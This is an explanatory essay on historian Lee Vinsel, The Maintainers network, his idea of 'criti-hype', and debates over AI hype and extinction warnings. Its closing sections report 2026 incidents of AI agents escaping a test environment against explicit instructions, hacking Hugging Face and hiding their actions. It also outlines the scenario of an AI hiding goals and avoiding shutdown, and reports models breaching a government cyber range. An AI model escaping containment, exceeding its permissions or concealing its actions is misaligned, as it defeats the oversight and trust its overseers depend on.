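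At the December 2020 talk, Jean Kumagai, an editor at the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, asked what society might lose if it moved money from innovation to maintenance. By Brock's account, Vinsel and Russell thought that neglect costs more in the end and that well-kept infrastructure can become a platform for true innovations. This only partly answers the question, because money spent on an old bridge, even if well spent, is not available for a new vaccine.

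The *American Archivist* reviewer, who had won a professional award for innovation, notes that the book ends up calling for a different kind of innovation, aimed at making institutions more caring and easier to sustain. Brandão is more enthusiastic and wants every policymaker to read the book, but reports that readers widely treat it as a manifesto rather than a full policy study. He adds that some critics find its cases too American, and responds with the example of Brazil's Brumadinho dam, whose 2019 collapse he blames on neglected maintenance.

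Vinsel has since put more emphasis on actual innovation, as opposed to innovation-speak. In February 2026 the Association of Research Libraries (ARL) held a two-day institute near Chicago titled "Unlock Innovation", with publicity inviting librarians to "Exit as a game changer." Vinsel's keynote was about "the Folly of Innovation-Speak and the Need for Actual Innovation". According to the abstract in ARL's *Unlock Innovation*, actual innovation is the introduction of new things and processes into society, and innovation-speak often has almost nothing to do with it.

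### What became of The Maintainers

Further conferences followed in 2017 and 2019, and grants turned the network into an organization with staff. In December 2018 SUNY Poly (2018), the New York college where Russell had become a dean, announced $198,000 from the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, a funder of scientific and economic research. The money was for a group of "information maintainers", such as archivists and open-source programmers, and another of people who study the maintenance workforce or make policy on it. The Sloan Foundation (2019) added $45,824 toward the third conference, then $599,641 over three years from 2020. A last Sloan grant of $249,995 in 2023 brought the total to about $1.1 million.

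The Siegel Family Endowment, a foundation concerned with technology's effects on society, was the other main supporter. It lists The Maintainers among the many organizations that shared one funding round of more than $10.4 million. According to the announcement's headline, the money was to support "Tech Innovation".

Vinsel was still one of three co-directors in June 2020, when Meyerson (2020), in *Sloan Foundation Award*, announced the largest grant under all three co-directors' names. He had probably stopped directing the network by 2023. That year's Sloan grant lists the person in charge as Lauren Dapena Fraiz, who had joined the staff in 2020. By May 2025, the co-directors were Dapena Fraiz and Liliana Coelho.

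Under the new staff, the network moved away from academic conferences. It went online during the pandemic and paid more than a dozen fellows, including community organizers, teachers, artists and repairers, to run events and write about their work. In Siegel Family Endowment's *A New Model for Distributing Leadership in Maintenance, Repair, and Care Work*, Coelho describes a repair cafe organizer who attended a mental health counselor's workshop and realized that the cafes were also places where people checked on one another.

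The money then ran out. Coelho (2025) announced in *Concluding the Grant Funded Period* that the two paid co-directors would step back in July 2025. According to a case study by the Siegel Family Endowment (2026), the search for new funding had failed, and former fellows, especially those outside universities or outside the United States, had asked the staff not to close the network. Siegel paid for a year of planning. The staff archived the network's published work on a free public platform and wrote a study guide, and an interim steering committee took over on August 1, according to Dapena Fraiz (2025) in *Where We're Going… A New Network-led Chapter!*.

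In January 2026 the network still had a website, a newsletter and a mailing list. Its committee members received small stipends, but it had no full-time staff. Coelho and Dapena Fraiz were unsure whether this arrangement would last.

Educopia, the nonprofit that managed The Maintainers' finances until 2025, writes that the early conferences were too abstract for many of the practitioners whose work had inspired them, and that this problem continued after the network hired staff. Events took more effort than a small team could easily manage, and several proposals for a larger program went unfunded. Dapena Fraiz calls the breadth of the subject "a strength and a curse".

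It is also hard to say what the network achieved. Siegel claims in a case study that the network's members can successfully counter the myth of innovation, but the evidence is a count of events, fellows and publications, and a story about a stranger at a textile event who had heard of The Maintainers. Coelho acknowledges that attendance is much easier to record than what people did afterwards. The network left direct policy work to its partners, and it usually did not reach home health aides, parks workers or mechanics.

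## What does Vinsel say about technology criticism and AI?

Vinsel thinks many critics of technology believe too much of what companies tell them. In *The Innovation Delusion*, he and Russell mostly criticized people who sell or praise new things. A few months later he turned to the critics, many of them his colleagues in STS. In "You're Doing It Wrong: Notes on Criticism and Technology Hype", an essay published on Medium in February 2021, he called their mistake "criti-hype" and defined it as "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype."

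### How criticism can feed hype

Vinsel faults critics who, when a company announces that its product will change everything, assume that the product works as described and go straight to what could go wrong. Johnson quotes him in *'Be Curious, Not judgmental' or What AI Critics Get Wrong!* as saying that such critics "invert boosters' messages". They still predict extraordinary change, but replace the promised benefits with dangers.

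Vinsel's best-known examples are about social media. Shoshana Zuboff, a retired Harvard Business School professor, argued in *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019) that companies such as Google and Facebook collect enough data about people to predict and shape what they do. In *The Social Dilemma*, a 2020 Netflix documentary, former technology workers warn that the platforms they helped build manipulate their users. Vinsel objects that neither the book nor the film offers good evidence that the companies have that much power. A company can collect personal data and sell targeted advertising without changing what people buy or how they vote. Much of the argument that the advertising works comes from the companies selling it.

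Vinsel thinks criti-hype serves the technology industry. Belshaw's *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug* describes how the writer Cory Doctorow took up the idea. Doctorow writes of a "mind-control ray" that Mark Zuckerberg keeps promoting to investors. Investors who believe that Meta can make people buy things have a good reason to invest in it, and a frightening documentary may persuade them as well as a sales presentation would.

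Critics gain too, because Vinsel points out that since the 1990s university researchers have won grants to study the social and ethical side of one "emerging technology" after another, and a grant application is stronger if the technology is about to transform the world than if it may never work. People with more ordinary problems lose out. Vinsel uses the historian David Brock's phrase "wishful worries" for problems that it would be nice to have.

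Vinsel has good reason to ask for evidence. His claims about the effects of criti-hype are less well supported, since nobody has measured how much money or public belief it brings to a company. His objection also doesn't answer some of the charges against social media. Collecting personal data without meaningful consent is a harm even if the resulting ads barely work.

### Advice to managers on generative AI

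Vinsel applied the same reasoning to AI in a 2023 article for *MIT Sloan Management Review*. ChatGPT had come out in November 2022, and funding for generative AI, which produces text or images on request, had risen from $613 million in 2022 to $2.3 billion in 2023. *MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East* also published the article, under the title *Don't Get Distracted by the Hype Around Generative AI* and the subtitle "Tech bubbles are bad information environments."

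Vinsel says much of what managers hear during a bubble comes from people with a reason to exaggerate: consultancies, vendors, industry analysts, and news media afraid of missing out. He also argues, following the business scholars Brent Goldfarb and David Kirsch, that bubbles need a story about where the technology is going. He thinks the early stories are almost always wrong because nobody can foresee what people will do with a new tool.

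His main example is job forecasts. In 2016, researchers at Oxford University and the consultancy Deloitte used a US Department of Labor database to argue that automation would probably eliminate many jobs by 2030. Vinsel wrote that, seven years later, the trends didn't seem to support this. Researchers at OpenAI and the University of Pennsylvania had since used the same database to predict how many jobs the new AI systems would affect, and he saw little reason to trust their forecast more.

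Vinsel grouped AI enthusiasts with alarmed critics, repeating his argument about criti-hype without using the term. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had claimed that AI would eclipse the agricultural, industrial and internet revolutions combined. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, had called for a six-month ban on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Vinsel called both visions "feverish" and disconnected from what businesses could reliably do with the tools they had.

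He advised starting with the questions "What do we know?" and "What is the evidence?" He wanted companies to make workers disclose their use of generative AI and to consider limiting the data they entered, since Samsung employees had leaked confidential material by typing it into ChatGPT. Workers also needed to check the output, because ChatGPT invented references. He saw no evidence that a company would fall behind if it paused to think.

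The technology then improved far more than a reader of the article would have expected. By December 2026, more than a billion people used AI, and the best models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The Decoder's "OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning..." (May 2026) reported that an OpenAI model had disproved a geometry conjecture the mathematician Paul Erdős made in 1946, and that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof. These results do not refute any forecast by Vinsel, because he had made none about capabilities. But he had quoted Amara's law, that people overestimate a technology's effects in the short run and underestimate them in the long run, and his advice drew almost entirely on the first half.

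The evidence on profits is much more favorable to Vinsel. McKinsey (August 2026), in "The state of AI in 2026", found that the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit had stayed at 37%. McKinsey is a consultancy, one of the groups Vinsel had warned about, so a disappointing result from it is more believable. Hong (2026), in *Tech Hype is Cannibalizing the Future*, cites a consultancy forecast that AI would add between $2.6 trillion and $4.4 trillion to the economy as an example of the precise-sounding numbers that politicians mistake for evidence. Hong adds that people usually forget such predictions by the time anyone could check them. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton predicted that machines would completely outperform radiologists within five years.

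The McKinsey figure still needs to be read with some care, because it counts companies that report an effect of any size, and more than a third do. A technology can also be useful without raising profits. Vinsel cites Nicholas Carr, a writer on business and technology, who argued in 2004 that digital tools often give a company only a short-lived advantage because its competitors soon adopt them too. If that has happened with AI, customers may have received much of the benefit. Vinsel's caution has therefore held up better as advice about spending than as a prediction of what AI could do.

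### Starting from suffering

After telling critics what to avoid in the 2021 essay, Vinsel suggested what they should study instead in "Start Where the Pain Is", published in his newsletter on April 5, 2024. Neil Selwyn, who researches education and technology at Monash University in Australia, describes the newsletter essay in detail in a piece of the same title on the website of the National Education Policy Center (NEPC) in the United States.

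Vinsel complains that researchers who publicly condemn injustice often choose topics that have little to do with it. They read about a new product, see a conceptual threat in it and write about that threat without asking how many people use the product. He calls some of these technologies "barely existing". Choosing such topics can bring them citations, book contracts and grants.

Vinsel wants researchers to start with the ways people are suffering now, such as unsafe housing, dirty water or stress, and read what other scholars have found about those problems. They would ask how technology contributes only after that, treating it as one cause among many. They might then find that a technology matters very little, which is hard for a researcher to conclude after writing a whole book about it.

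Vinsel's model for technology criticism is *Left to Our Own Devices* (2022), in which the sociologist Julia Ticona studied how people in insecure jobs use their phones. She recruited people in phone stores, gas stations and convenience stores, rather than starting with the "sharing economy" apps that were attracting most of the attention, and slowly learned how phones fitted into their working lives. Research on the "digital divide" usually treats lack of access as the harm, but the people Ticona met had access, and it tied them more closely to a labor market that profits from inequality.

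Selwyn finds the same problem in his own field. He had been tempted to criticize emotion-detecting AI and headbands that read pupils' brain activity, but hardly any schools use them. Software that watches students during online exams caused an outcry in the pandemic. It was egregious where universities adopted it, but most never did. Students and teachers suffer more from bad everyday platforms, money troubles and overwork.

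Selwyn also considers the objection that somebody should watch for harms before they spread. He doubts that academic criticism stopped the headbands, and thinks many companies are mainly selling an idea to investors. That is a reasonable guess about headbands, but it can't be a general rule. In Vinsel's own history of the car, millions of people already depended on the cars that produced the smog by the time Congress set strict limits on exhaust. If researchers wait for widespread suffering, the technology may already be very hard to change.

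The 2024 essay's implication for AI may also have changed since Vinsel wrote it. AI now has a billion users, so it is not a "barely existing" technology. By Vinsel's standard, it has become a proper subject of study, provided that researchers look at what it does in people's lives.

### Asking why people use technologies

Vinsel made that demand more sharply in his August 2025 essay "Against Narcissistic-Sociopathic Technology Studies, or Why Do People USE Technologies?" Critics are welcome to attack the bad effects of social media, "which seem real enough", he writes in a passage quoted in Petit Fours' *On curiosity, critical affects, and AIxHealth* (2025). But he argues that criticism has to start from a realistic picture of the world. When a technology has so many kinds of users, critics have to work to understand them and can't rely on personal experience alone.

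In October 2025 Vinsel discussed the essay with Charley Johnson, who writes the newsletter *Untangled*. Johnson has many complaints about AI himself, including bias, water use and the taking of creators' work, and had felt that these views conflicted with being curious about users. Vinsel replied that "you can hold any ethical principle you want" and still try to understand other people.

Johnson connects this to criti-hype. A critic who judges the technology tends to treat it as the cause of a large problem, which exaggerates its power and hides the institutions around it. Research on how people use the technology would show those institutions. A study of how organizations use generative AI might find that much of the adoption is for show, as Johnson suspects. Other studies could reveal changes in how students learn or in the relationships of people who talk to chatbots for company. The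 two men also discussed the worry that, once technology has become a political subject, being curious about it concedes ground to "the other side."

In *Accounting for Computing*, a talk he released on his podcast in August 2026, Vinsel extended the proposal to the past. He argued that nobody has yet put together a social and economic history of how fifty years of digital technology changed everyday life at work, in church, at school and at home. One scholar could not do it alone, so he invited others to join. His November 2026 discussion "Our AI Moment" addressed AI directly, with guests including danah boyd, formerly of Microsoft Research, according to New Books Network.

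This approach works well for finding out whether and why a technology matters to people, but much less well for studying dangers that users cannot see. Interviews with people who use a chatbot to write emails would not show whether the same model can break into a company's network. This limitation matters because other writers now use "criti-hype" mostly in arguments about extreme risks.

### "Criti-hype" and warnings of extinction

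In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a young researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned and warned that AI could escape human control and kill everyone. Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher who stayed at the company, agreed the danger was real and put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10%.

Richard Seymour, a British socialist writer, responded in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). He quotes Vinsel's definition and says it describes "exactly" what happens when an industry announces that its own product could wipe out humanity. By that logic, if AI is powerful enough to kill everyone, it must also be worth a huge investment. The warning also justifies the companies' existence, because people who see themselves as conscientious can say they must build AI before someone worse does. Seymour accepts that Coxon and Hubinger mean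 what they say.

Seymour also argues that a large language model has no more internal goals than a thermostat. He is responding to the usual story of AI disaster, in which a system acquires a goal its makers did not intend, hides it, and works out that it should avoid being switched off and gain resources. Researchers may describe a model as having goals because this helps them predict its output, but he thinks they are mistaken when they treat the description as a cause that could produce further goals.

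Vinsel's definition is about critics who accept claims without evidence. It doesn't address whether machines can have goals, so no part of this second argument comes from it. In his 2023 article he called talk of a threat to humanity feverish, and he has been willing to discuss AI doom as hype. He was the guest on Vice's podcast episode *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All*, though Vice wrote that title and the joke in the episode notes that people who say AI could ruin us are selling something. In the 2023 article he argued only that managers could learn nothing from such visions about the tools in front of them, not that an AI catastrophe was impossible.

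The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna made a case similar to Seymour's in their 2025 book *The AI Con*, which treats AI as elaborate autocomplete and talk of existential risk as a scam. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball calls extinction by AI a story that the industry has imposed.

### A warning can help a seller and still be true

Jacobin published a reply by Leigh Phillips, *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026), the day after Seymour's article. Phillips admits that suspicion is reasonable after the expensive excitement about cryptocurrency and the metaverse, and that people have predicted doom many times, from overpopulation, the Y2K computer bug or black holes made in a particle accelerator. But Phillips points out that the wolf was real in the end in the fable of the boy who cried wolf. False alarms make people slower to respond to a real danger,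 Phillips argues, so people should judge each warning on its own evidence.

Y2K is an odd item on that list, because programmers spent years repairing old software before the date changed, and their work was partly why so little went wrong. As a co-founder of The Maintainers, Vinsel would have reason to notice this, since successful maintenance often makes the original warning look exaggerated.

Phillips's own evidence is a set of incidents from 2026. A large group of OpenAI's agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves, escaped a closed test environment against explicit instructions. They reached the internet, hacked the AI development platform Hugging Face and tried to hide what they had done. Anthropic and Meta then admitted that their models had also escaped containment during testing.

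Stronger evidence came from outside the companies. The UK AI Security Institute (December 2026), a government body, reported in "GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date" that both OpenAI models had compromised its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. The network was hardened, and the institute had not planted any way in. An earlier OpenAI model had never succeeded. But the conditions favored the models because the institute had turned off their safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave them extra access at the start.

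These results make it very hard to dismiss warnings about AI and hacking as advertising. They also weaken the comparison with a thermostat, because the network is compromised whether or not the model really has a goal. But a break-in on a test network is far less serious than human extinction, and the tests don't support Hubinger's specific figure of 10%. Vinsel's demand for evidence is useful here if people apply it to each claim separately. There is now good evidence that AI can hack well, but estimates of the chance of extinction still rest mostly on judgment.

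The best defense of the term is that hype can do damage even when it is accurate. In *Deconstructing AI Hype* (2026), Green, Shreya Chowdhary and Justine Zhang argue that the usual complaint about false claims misses the real problem, which is that hype helps the AI industry gather money and power, spreads AI quickly through society and leaves the public little say in its direction. They want organized opposition because teaching people to spot errors would not fix that. On this view, a correct warning can still strengthen the company that issues it, for example by persuading a government that only this company can be trusted to build the technology.

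This is a good reason to ask who gains from a warning, but not a reason to disbelieve it. Warnings also don't always help the industry. Phillips reports that in September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently and pause advanced AI research until the United States had strict safety rules. A company looking for investment would probably not want that law.

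The label may also hurt the people who use it most. Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* argues that the left has largely refused to engage seriously with AI and has left the debate to the right. It quotes an OpenAI employee who says the same. That employee is not neutral, but a word that lets people dismiss a warning without examining it could easily make the problem worse. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* treats catastrophic harm from AI as a clear risk, whether or not extinction is one, and asks why private companies should have so much power over the outcome. It therefore avoids choosing between the two camps.
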